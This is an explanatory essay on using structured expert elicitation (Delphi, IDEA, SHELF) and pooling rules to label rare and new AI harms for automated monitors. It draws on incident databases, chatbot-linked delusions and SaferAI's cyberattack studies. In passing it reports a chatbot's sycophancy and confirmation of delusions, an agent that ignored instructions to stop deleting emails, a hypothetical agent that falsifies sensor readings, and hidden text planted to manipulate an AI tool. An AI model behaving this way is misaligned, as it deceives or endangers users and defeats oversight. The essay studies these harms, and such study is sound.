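# Expert elicitation and aggregation for labelling rare and new AI harms

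## What a harm label is, and what is lost without records

Expert elicitation is the practice of collecting judgements from knowledgeable people when there are too few records to answer a question by counting. Risk analysts use it for events such as dam failures and volcanic eruptions, and its use in AI safety is newer. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails or running code) rely on automated monitors to spot harmful behaviour, and those monitors learn from examples that somebody has already judged. There are many such examples for a common harm like spam, but there may be only a handful or none for a rare or new harm, so expert judgement has to substitute for the missing cases.

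### How a monitor learns from labels

A monitor is an automated classifier that reads AI inputs, outputs or actions and flags those it classifies as harmful. Suppose a company wants one to catch investment scams that people write with its chatbot. An item is the single thing the monitor classifies, which here is one message but could elsewhere be a whole conversation or a log of an agent's actions. Staff collect a few thousand messages and give each a label, meaning a verdict. A hard label is one category, such as "scam". A soft label is a probability or a spread over categories, such as 0.7 for "scam" and 0.3 for "honest advertising". To keep the staff consistent, the company gives them a rubric, a set of written criteria for choosing the label, such as "a promise of guaranteed returns makes the message a scam".

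During training, the classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1. A training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its next score is a little closer to the label. After many rounds, messages that resemble the labelled scams get high scores, even if they were not in the training set. The company picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any message that scores above it. Training doesn't check the labels against what happened to victims or their bank accounts, so the classifier learns to predict the labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from radiology, where diagnostic tools learn to predict what radiologists would diagnose.

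The company needs more labelled items to test the monitor, and it keeps these out of the training set. Say 20 of 10,000 test messages are real scams. The prevalence (the share of items that are truly harmful) is then 0.2%. If the monitor flags 15 of the 20, its sensitivity (the share of harmful items it catches) is 75%. If it also flags 100 of the 9,980 harmless messages, its false-positive rate is about 1%.

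Both measures also apply to human labellers, who can miss scams and wrongly flag honest advertisers. Random errors, such as a tired labeller's occasional wrong click, do not depend on an item's content within its true class. Systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of item, as when a labeller treats every mention of cryptocurrency as fraud. A monitor can learn this mistake as if it were part of the definition of a scam.

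### Three questions about one harm

People can ask together how likely scams are, whether a particular item is harmful, and whether harm in fact followed, but the answers come from different sources.

Forecasters mostly estimate likelihood. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for drawing judgements from experts that reduces known biases and records the experts' reasons. An organiser might ask three fraud investigators to write down, separately and with their reasons, the chance that a voice-cloning scam will cost a single bank $100 million next year. Aggregation combines their judgements into one number. If they answer 5%, 10% and 15%, a plain average gives 10%. Organisers can later score the experts against what happened. An expert is well calibrated if the things she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Because it can take a long time for a large fraud to happen, organisers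 also use seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn, such as how many fraud complaints the police logged last year.

Even if all of that goes well, the company still won't know which of today's messages is a scam. The 10% applies to a bank over a year, while the monitor has to judge a single message. To use the forecast for that, somebody has to assume what the fraud would look like in a message and how often innocent messages look the same, then decide how much suspicion justifies a flag. A soft label of 0.7 resembles a forecast, but it is about what the message is, and later events may never confirm it.

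Whether harm followed a message is a fact about what happened afterwards, which an expert cannot learn from the message alone. The recipient may have deleted it or lost her savings, and a bank statement can show which. Judging whether the message is a scam does not settle the question either, because a scam may fool nobody and a truthful message can precede a ruinous investment. Only records can answer the question, and sometimes even they are not enough. Blaming an AI system for a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues concede in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it may be impossible to establish whether such a claim is true.

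### The construct gap

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term "construct gap" for the difference between what a decision-maker cares about, the construct *Y*<sup>c</sup>, and what the label captures, the recorded outcome *Y*. Their main case is a child-abuse hotline in the United States, where call workers must decide which reports deserve a home visit. The workers care about whether the child is at risk, but the models that assist them predict only whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home, because that is what the records contain. This label treats a child in danger as a low-priority case if the family could improve with help.

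Recorded outcomes have two further defects that carry over to AI harms. A home visit may itself reduce the danger, so a year without incident afterwards does not prove that the call was a false alarm. Visit outcomes also exist only for cases where a worker chose to order a visit, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Similarly, a company that cuts off a suspicious conversation never learns how it would have ended.

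Expert judgement can narrow the gap, since call workers recognise dangers that data on removals from the home does not capture. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore train a model on the workers' decisions where these appear confident and consistent, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. A model trained on removals missed some high-risk cases that the workers had recognised, and the mixed labels improved precision on those cases. The method assumes that consistency indicates correctness, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, which the data alone cannot rule out.

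The hotline at least has two imperfect sources to compare. For a harm with no recorded cases, there is only expert opinion, and no independent way to check how far that opinion is from the construct.

### What the incident records hold

The best-known public collection of cases is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative and modelled on aviation accident databases. In mid-November 2026 the highest entry number on display was 1828, which is only roughly the total. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reported that the database held more than 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Entries start from public reports, usually news stories. Anyone can submit these reports, and the editors also search for them. According to Paeth and colleagues, the editors accept alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system,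 and file harms that have yet to occur or come to light as "issues".

One entry can cover many harms. Incident 1824, for example, covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects cases from the news. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in the same month, roughly ten times the other count. Different methods and definitions probably explain much of the difference, and neither count measures the rate of harm.

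Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has tried to make such entries comparable. Its framework, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), counts something as an AI harm only if an AI system is directly linked to an entity that experienced harm or a risk of harm. It separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological injury. It also grades how close the harm came. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near-miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is an issue.

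CSET's annotators had press reports to work from, but they still disagreed about intangible harms more often than about tangible ones. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some readers might see this as an annoyance, and others as emotional distress to the referee or the fans.

The larger problem is the harms that never enter the database. Hoffmann notes that it depends on journalism and so over-represents whatever attracts attention. Hoffmann and Frase found that English-language articles made up more than 99% of its reports in March 2023. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July 2026, at least fifteen of them from Kosovo. Atherton, one of the database's editors, found the Kosovo incidents after noticing reports of fake election videos and searching back through the local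 press, which shows how much the database can miss. He warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, added five years after it happened.

Some harms don't happen at a particular time and place, so journalists have no event to report. Hoffmann mentions the effects of over-reliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships. A harm without a name is also hard to report, because individual cases look unrelated until somebody sees what they have in common.

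The entries are also of limited use for training a monitor, because they collect reports about events and seldom include the messages or logs that a monitor would have read. Paeth and colleagues point out that device logs can be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. The category labels on the entries have errors too. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) had a language model rate the severity of each incident, and his spot checks suggested that around a fifth of the ratings differed from a human's by one or two points.

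### Rare, foreseen and unforeseen harms

How much experts can do about a gap in the records depends on its cause. A rare harm is of a known, defined type but has few recorded cases. One example is an AI agent that keeps destroying a user's files after being told to stop. Atherton's list includes an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite being told to stop. For rare harms, experts can use real cases to rule on borderline items, identify which details mattered, and write variants in other settings.

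A foreseen new harm is one that someone has described but that has no recorded case. An example would be an agent that runs a water plant and falsifies the sensor readings to meet a target, provided no plant had reported this happening. Experts can supply the definition, the rubric, likely warning signs and invented examples, but they cannot show that real cases will resemble the invented ones.

An unforeseen harm is one that nobody had described when the labels were made. In May 2026 a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden text meant to manipulate an AI tool. Someone labelling chatbot logs in 2015 would probably have had no category for such text and would have labelled it as whatever it resembled, most likely "harmless". No rubric can cover an unforeseen harm, but experts can spend time with a system without a checklist and report when something seems wrong.

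### A hard case: chatbots and delusions

These distinctions are hard to apply to conversations in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard experimented with such chatbots and had a "gut feeling" that they were risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He published the concern in an August 2023 editorial. PsyPost reports that he made up examples because there were no verified cases. In one, a user was convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. The editorial therefore described a foreseen new harm, with a proposed mechanism and sample items.

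The warning did not lead to labels. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. A transcript in which the chatbot agreed about the spying would not have fitted any of the three categories they were looking for.

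In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

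Before a harm has a category, unease like the testers' is about as much as experts can offer. Strictly speaking, though, people had foreseen both sycophancy and delusions fed by chatbots, because they had described them. If a description is never added to the rubric, the monitor is no more able to detect the harm than if nobody had described it.

Records from journalists followed in the spring of 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* groups several people under one number, based on four press articles. One is a man whom police reportedly killed after he had asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. An automatic classifier filed the entry under "overreliance and unsafe use". By October, OpenAI had written detailed guides to such conversations and had clinicians review them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07%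 of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A labeller would now have a category for the spying transcript, so the same text would get a different label than it did in 2023.

It is much harder to say whether harm followed. OpenAI's percentages concern signs of illness in users, and the construct gap remains because a user can show those signs without the chatbot having made anything worse. Medical records come closer to measuring harm. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard's group searched the files of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 in whom chatbot use seemed to have done harm. The search could find only what staff had written down, and Østergaard believes that far more cases went undetected. He attributes part of the rise in recorded cases over time to greater awareness among staff, which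 would mean that naming the harm helped to produce the records of it.

The study does not establish causation. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* reports the same limit across the field. It describes "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term and says the evidence so far cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen the condition. The fullest records include both the conversation and the clinical history. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had both for a man in his thirties. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, but the episode was substance-induced, so it is still uncertain how much the chatbot contributed.

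Østergaard has since hypothesised that chatbots can also feed mania. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) describes posing as a user in at least a mildly manic state. ChatGPT praised his energy, pitched his astrology-based cryptocurrency and drafted a flirtatious text to a waitress. He concedes that this was a single conversation and that he may have led the chatbot on. A labeller could still use the transcript as an example of such reinforcement, but it cannot show how often real patients get replies like these or what happens to them afterwards.

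## How structured elicitation draws a judgement from an expert

Østergaard's 2023 warning about chatbots and delusions began as one psychiatrist's hunch. If an AI company had asked him how many users would come to harm, he could have given a number, but nobody could have told how much of it came from his patients, a case he had just read about or the wording of the question. Under an elicitation protocol, the organiser decides beforehand who answers, what each term in the question means, when the experts may talk to each other and what they have to write down, so that somebody else can later check or repeat the exercise.

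Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, argue that expert judgement deserves the same scrutiny as measured data. They recommend ten to twenty people with varied backgrounds rather than a single authority, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. They concede that a protocol cannot guarantee an accurate answer. Its main use is to reduce certain errors of judgement that psychologists can induce in people almost at will.

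### Four biases and the steps against them

Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, demonstrated it on people who attended his training courses. He asked them how probable it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how probable it was that the count was above 2 million. About 90 people got the 8 million question first, and about 90 got the other first. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities to both. To limit anchoring, Hemming and colleagues have experts think about the lowest and highest plausible values before they give a best guess. They also prefer to hold back background data until everyone has answered once.

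People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily, a bias called availability. O'Hagan gives the example of plane and train crashes, which make headlines, while far more common car crashes rarely do. Experts on AI harms face the same problem because much of what they know about past incidents comes from the press. One remedy, described in Healthcare Economist's summary of O'Hagan's article, is to give every expert the same dossier of evidence at the start. This conflicts with holding data back to prevent anchoring, so an organiser has to decide which bias is the bigger danger.

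Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. In some studies, people's 95% certain ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time. O'Hagan warns that researchers may have picked questions with surprising answers, which would make people look more overconfident than they are. But he also suspects that people cannot tell "95% sure" from "almost sure". When he asked course participants for an upper limit on the time a taxi would need to reach Heathrow Airport, their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked them to be "95% sure" or "almost sure". The IDEA protocol therefore lets experts choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it.

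Group pressure arises once experts talk to each other. Junior people defer to senior ones, a forceful speaker can sway the others, and a group that wants to agree may avoid awkward ideas and become overconfident. Organisers can keep the experts apart, or let them talk but collect private answers before and after the discussion.

### Delphi: anonymous rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four of the seven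 were economists. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after several rounds the range had narrowed to 167 to 360.

The organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, returns a summary of the answers without names, and asks the experts to answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The organiser calculates the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, and anyone whose answer falls outside it has to defend it or reconsider. Suppose most of a panel put the chance of a large voice-cloning fraud between 5% and 15%, and one investigator says 40%. She might explain that she has seen a gang rehearsing such a fraud, and the others can take that into account without knowing who said it. After the last round, the organiser reports a statistic such as the median as the group's answer.

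*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that answers drew closer together with each round in most of RAND's experiments. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because people may change their answers after learning something or because they don't have to defend an answer near the middle, and nobody could check the bomb estimate against the truth. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also published by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaire methods.

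### IDEA: private estimates around one discussion

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a modified Delphi that grew out of the Australian government's need for better judgements about biosecurity. Its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. The main difference from Delphi is that the experts talk to each other openly, but only once, between two private estimates.

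In the investigation phase, experts clarify what the question means, look for evidence and write down a first answer. They may consult anyone except the other participants. The organiser then shows everybody's answers on a graph under codenames. In the discussion, a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The discussion is meant to share evidence and find out whether the experts have read the question differently. They do not have to agree. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, often by taking a plain average.

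For quantities, Hemming and colleagues recommend a question in four steps. Applied to the number of a bank's customers who will lose money to voice-cloned calls next year, it would run:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the number could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

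Experts will choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales the ranges before comparing them. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, then:

- new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose one investigator gives a lower bound of 140, an upper bound of 350 and a best guess of 200, with 60% confidence. At a common level of 80%, S/C is 80/60, or 1.33. The lower bound becomes 200 − 60 × 1.33 = 120, and the upper bound becomes 200 + 150 × 1.33 = 400. A colleague gives bounds of 110 and 380 and the same best guess, with 90% confidence. Her original range is wider, but at 80% it shrinks to between 120 and 360, so she is the more certain of the two. The formula only scales the range in proportion, which is good enough for a graph but doesn't model what the expert believes. Hemming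 and colleagues cut off impossible values, such as a probability above 1, and tell experts to correct any rescaled range that misrepresents them.

In one worked example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less. The other, codenamed LouLou, guessed high enough to bring the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. A single case proves little about the protocol, but it shows how much one outlier can distort a small group's average, and why Hemming and colleagues would rather discuss an outlier than delete it.

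For the probability of a single event, the protocol has a three-step version that leaves out the last question. An expert who says that a fraud is 10% likely, with a lower bound of 5% and an upper bound of 20%, would otherwise have to say how likely it is that her probability is right, which most people find hard to think about.

### SHELF: a group that agrees on a distribution

O'Hagan and his colleague Jeremy Oakley teach the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which ends with the group agreeing on a probability distribution. A distribution gives the probability of every possible value, whereas the basic version of IDEA yields only a best estimate and a range. In a 2019 article, O'Hagan describes a SHELF exercise in which experts judged how many elderly people in the UK would develop long-term illnesses.

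A facilitator first goes through the evidence dossier with the experts and fixes the definition of the quantity to be estimated. Each expert then makes an estimate alone. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) lists several methods for this step. With the quartile method, an expert names three values that divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. For the bank's customers these might be 130, 200 and 320, meaning she thinks a number below 130 is as likely as one above 320. With the roulette method, she places chips on a grid of ranges, putting more chips on the ranges she thinks are more likely to contain the answer.

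The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and shows the group all the distributions, and the experts explain why theirs differ. The group then has to settle on one distribution, so the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, for example what probability this observer would give to more than 300 victims. The experts don't have to agree with each other. One can accept that the observer would give some weight to a colleague's argument even if she rejects it herself. The facilitator fits a final distribution to these answers and checks with the group that it implies nothing they find absurd.

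Facilitated discussion lets experts test each other's arguments more thoroughly than anonymous questionnaires do, but it depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop the group from treating a confident speaker's view as that of the impartial observer. O'Hagan points out that averaging several people's judgements with a formula produces a result that none of them actually believes, and that a judgement negotiated by a group may also be a compromise that nobody holds.

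### Splitting a harm into steps

Experts may have no feel for the chance of a complicated harm but know a good deal about its parts. Organisers therefore often use decomposition, which means splitting the harm into steps and asking about each one on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded. For a voice-cloning fraud against a company, the steps could be that the gang (A) gets a usable recording of the director's voice, (B) reaches an employee who can make payments, (C) persuades the employee to pay and (D) gets the payment past the bank's checks. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then:

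P(success) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

If each of the four steps has a probability of 50%, the product is 6.25%. If the experts are slightly too pessimistic and say 60% each time, the product is about 13%, roughly double the correct figure. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so estimates of 60%, 40%, 60% and 40% give 5.8%. A bias shared by all the steps therefore distorts the result much more than scattered mistakes do, and experts who overrate AI at one step are likely to overrate it at the next.

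The expert also has to judge step D only for the gangs that have passed step C. Suppose half of all gangs are so skilled that they always pass both steps, while the other half fail both. Each step then has an overall success rate of 50%, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But the true chance of passing both is 50%, because any gang that passes C will also pass D.

A list of steps can also leave out ways to succeed. If a gang has two independent routes, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. An expert who considered only the first route would say 30%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that this limits how finely one should split an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But an expert who judges a broad step can allow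 for routes that nobody has listed, and experts who judge narrow steps may each picture a different attack, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that could really happen.

### SaferAI's pilot

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has applied these methods to AI misuse. Its pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), modelled a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, installs malware and steals data or money. The full model had six parts: the number of groups, the number of attempts, the probabilities of success at three steps, and the damage. The experts estimated only one of these, the probability that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware once the phishing has worked.

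Murray and colleagues used Cybench as evidence. It is a set of 40 hacking puzzles for testing AI models, and the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. They chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts how likely the criminals were to succeed with a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They gave the experts a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters in an earlier study had estimated as the chance of success without AI.

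SaferAI invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI, of whom eleven accepted. Two of these could not attend, so nine took part in the two-hour online workshop, and two of the nine left after the first hour. Murray and colleagues then excluded two of the remaining seven, who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers.

The procedure was a compressed version of IDEA. The experts worked in two separate groups and spent 15 minutes on each puzzle. They had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down an estimate with reasons, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise their estimates. They gave single figures, not ranges. The table uses the individual estimates that SaferAI published, including estimates for the first two puzzles from two people who left early. The last column is the plain average.

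| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A, final estimates | Group B, final estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

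Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a chance of 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest of these puzzles. The second range does not show how much the two groups disagreed. For the last puzzle, the three people in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while both people in Group B answered 38%, so the average of 58% was not close to anyone's answer.

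The experts' written reasons explain the gap between the two groups. Group A thought that many criminal gangs have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles are isolated exercises, whereas real malware has to cope with many connected problems at once. More puzzles would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how puzzle scores relate to real crime. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with the real task.

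The discussions changed how some members judged the puzzles. On the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B dropped from 75% to 30%, apparently because the others had cleared up a misreading. On the hardest, another wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on the puzzle's difficulty and more on how closely it resembled a real network. But because people spoke only within their own group, the five answers may amount to little more than two independent opinions.

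Anchoring may also have affected the estimates. The experts saw the 25% baseline before they first answered, and Group B's final estimates were never more than 13 points above it. Group B may instead have concluded that the puzzles prove little, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well the target was defended, or whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or just once. Participants who assumed different answers to these questions were in effect estimating different things.

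### What the December 2025 studies changed

In December 2025, SaferAI published a full methodology and an application to nine kinds of cyberattack, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Human experts estimated AI's effect for one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company. They now estimated ten factors instead of one, including the number of attackers and the damage per attack as well as the chance of success at each step. For some factors, the evidence came from BountyBench, which tests AI on real software flaws, instead of Cybench.

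Several changes addressed weaknesses of the pilot. The experts worked in their own time, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led the discussion between the rounds. SaferAI defined "can solve" a puzzle as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The experts also gave a lowest value, a highest value and a confidence level with each best guess. Hemming and colleagues would use the three-step question for the probability of a single event, but they allow all four steps for a percentage. The success rate of many similar attacks is closer to a percentage.

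This took far more time. The experts had to go twice through 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, each with up to four numbers and a written reason. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months, and in their methodology paper they estimate up to a month of part-time work for a single attack scenario. To save effort, they skipped any step that attackers already passed at least 85% of the time. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios they used language models in place of human experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

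The extra time did not remove the disagreement. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some experts tended to give wider ranges when their best guesses were far from everyone else's, but others hardly did. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine people. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

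SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would just accept the numbers he was given. It sent a cybersecurity expert a model with twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, but it matters because experts had reviewed all nine baseline models rather than building them from scratch.

Decomposition can help with rare harms and with new harms that people have foreseen, but not with unforeseen ones, because somebody has to describe an attack before anyone can split it into steps. More expert time cannot remove this limit, and Murray and colleagues accept that entirely novel AI-enabled threats would need a different approach.

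### When the question is about an item

SaferAI's estimates, like other forecasts, don't determine which category a particular item belongs in. A request for help getting past a firewall may come from a criminal or from a security tester hired by the firewall's owner, and somebody has to look at the request and decide.

Parts of the protocols are easy to apply to labelling. Labellers can give a private verdict with reasons, discuss the items they disagree on and then decide again privately. To prevent anchoring, the organiser can hide the monitor's score and other people's labels until each labeller has given a first verdict.

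Experts can also disagree about what a label should cover. Hemming and colleagues intend structured elicitation for questions of fact, not value judgements. Two fraud investigators might know everything about a message, including who sent it and why, and still disagree about whether a licensed adviser's wild exaggeration makes it a scam. No later event will prove either of them right. The company has to decide what its rubric should cover, and if it changes the rubric, it may have to relabel items it had already finished. Experts in an IDEA exercise clear up the wording so that they can estimate, but clearing up the wording may be most of a labeller's job.

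An investigator who gives a message 0.7 for "scam" may mean that she is unsure of the sender's intentions, that she expects seven in ten colleagues to agree with her, or that the message is fairly bad but not the worst she has seen. If the rubric makes intent the deciding factor, the organiser can use the three-step question to capture the first meaning, asking for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the sender meant to deceive.

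The list of categories can shift the answers. O'Hagan describes an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) in which people gave probabilities to reasons a car might not start. One group saw seven categories. The other saw the first three and a fourth for "all other problems", and gave higher probabilities to the three shared categories. People tend to spread probability fairly evenly over whatever categories they see. If a rubric names three types of scam and has one category for everything else, labellers may give too little weight to that last category, where a new kind of scam would have to go.

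Finally, there are far more items to label than there are events to estimate in a typical elicitation. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. At the pilot's pace of 15 minutes per message, 1,000 messages would take each expert 250 hours, and a training set may need several thousand. A company can use the full procedure to write the rubric and judge a few dozen disputed messages, but it needs a quicker method for the rest.

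## How several experts' judgements are combined

An IDEA exercise ends with several private estimates, and labelling usually ends with several verdicts on the same item. Combining them into one number or one label requires a rule, and different rules can give very different answers. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) survey these rules in *Opinion Pooling* and conclude that no single one works for every occasion. This section starts with the rules for probabilities because some of the rules for categories build on them.

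### Three kinds of average

Suppose three fraud investigators put the chance that voice-cloning scams will cost a certain bank $100 million next year at 1%, 2% and 20%.

The mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of the three estimates is 7.7%. It is the right answer if the organiser thinks that exactly one of the three is right and has no idea which. Its weakness with rare events is that the largest estimate dominates. If the first investigator changed her estimate from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold drop, the mean would fall only from 7.7% to 7.3%.

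The median is the middle answer, 2%. One wild guess cannot move it, so it is a safe choice when experts may have misread the question. But it would still be 2% if the third investigator had said 90%, even though he may be the only one who knows about a gang's plans.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

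o = p / (1 − p)

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The three odds are 0.0101, 0.0204 and 0.25, the pooled odds are 0.0372, and the pooled probability is 3.6%. The rule uses odds because evidence multiplies them. Evidence that doubles the odds moves an expert from 1% to about 2%, or from 10% to about 18%, and the rule counts these as changes of equal size. Small probabilities therefore have a large influence on the result, sometimes too large. If the first investigator said 0.01%, the pooled probability would drop to 0.8%, and if she said zero, it would be zero whatever the others thought. An organiser who uses this rule therefore needs to set a lowest permitted answer.

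For probabilities nearer the middle of the scale, the mean and the geometric mean of odds hardly differ. On the hardest puzzle in SaferAI's pilot, the mean of the experts' answers was 58% and the geometric mean of odds was 59%. The median was 70%, because it falls within the larger of the two groups.

With more than two categories, the result of geometric pooling also depends on how finely the rubric divides them. Suppose one labeller gives a message 40% for "investment scam", 10% for "romance scam" and 50% for "harmless", and a colleague gives 10%, 40% and 50%. Both put the total chance of a scam at 50%, and the arithmetic mean of their judgements is also 50%. But if the organiser takes the geometric mean for each category and rescales the results to total 100%, the two scam categories together get only 44%.

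### Extremising

Even a good average of experts' probabilities can be too close to 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random. Two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads, and each correctly puts the probability that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The best combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 4/5 if they saw separate flips, because the coin has then come up heads twice. Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases, and nobody can tell from the two answers alone which case applies.

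Extremising pushes a pooled forecast further away from a reference point. The simplest version uses even odds (a probability of 50%) as the reference point and raises the pooled odds to a power *a*:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

In the coin example, the pooled odds are 2, and a = 2 turns them into 4, which is a probability of 4/5. If both forecasters saw the same flip, the right value is a = 1, which leaves the odds at 2.

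*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for why averages are too close to 50%. The first is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an expert can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. This does not affect the median. The second is that sensible experts hedge because they know they are missing information. Each may stop at 60%, although someone with all the experts' evidence would be much more confident. Hedging affects all three averages.

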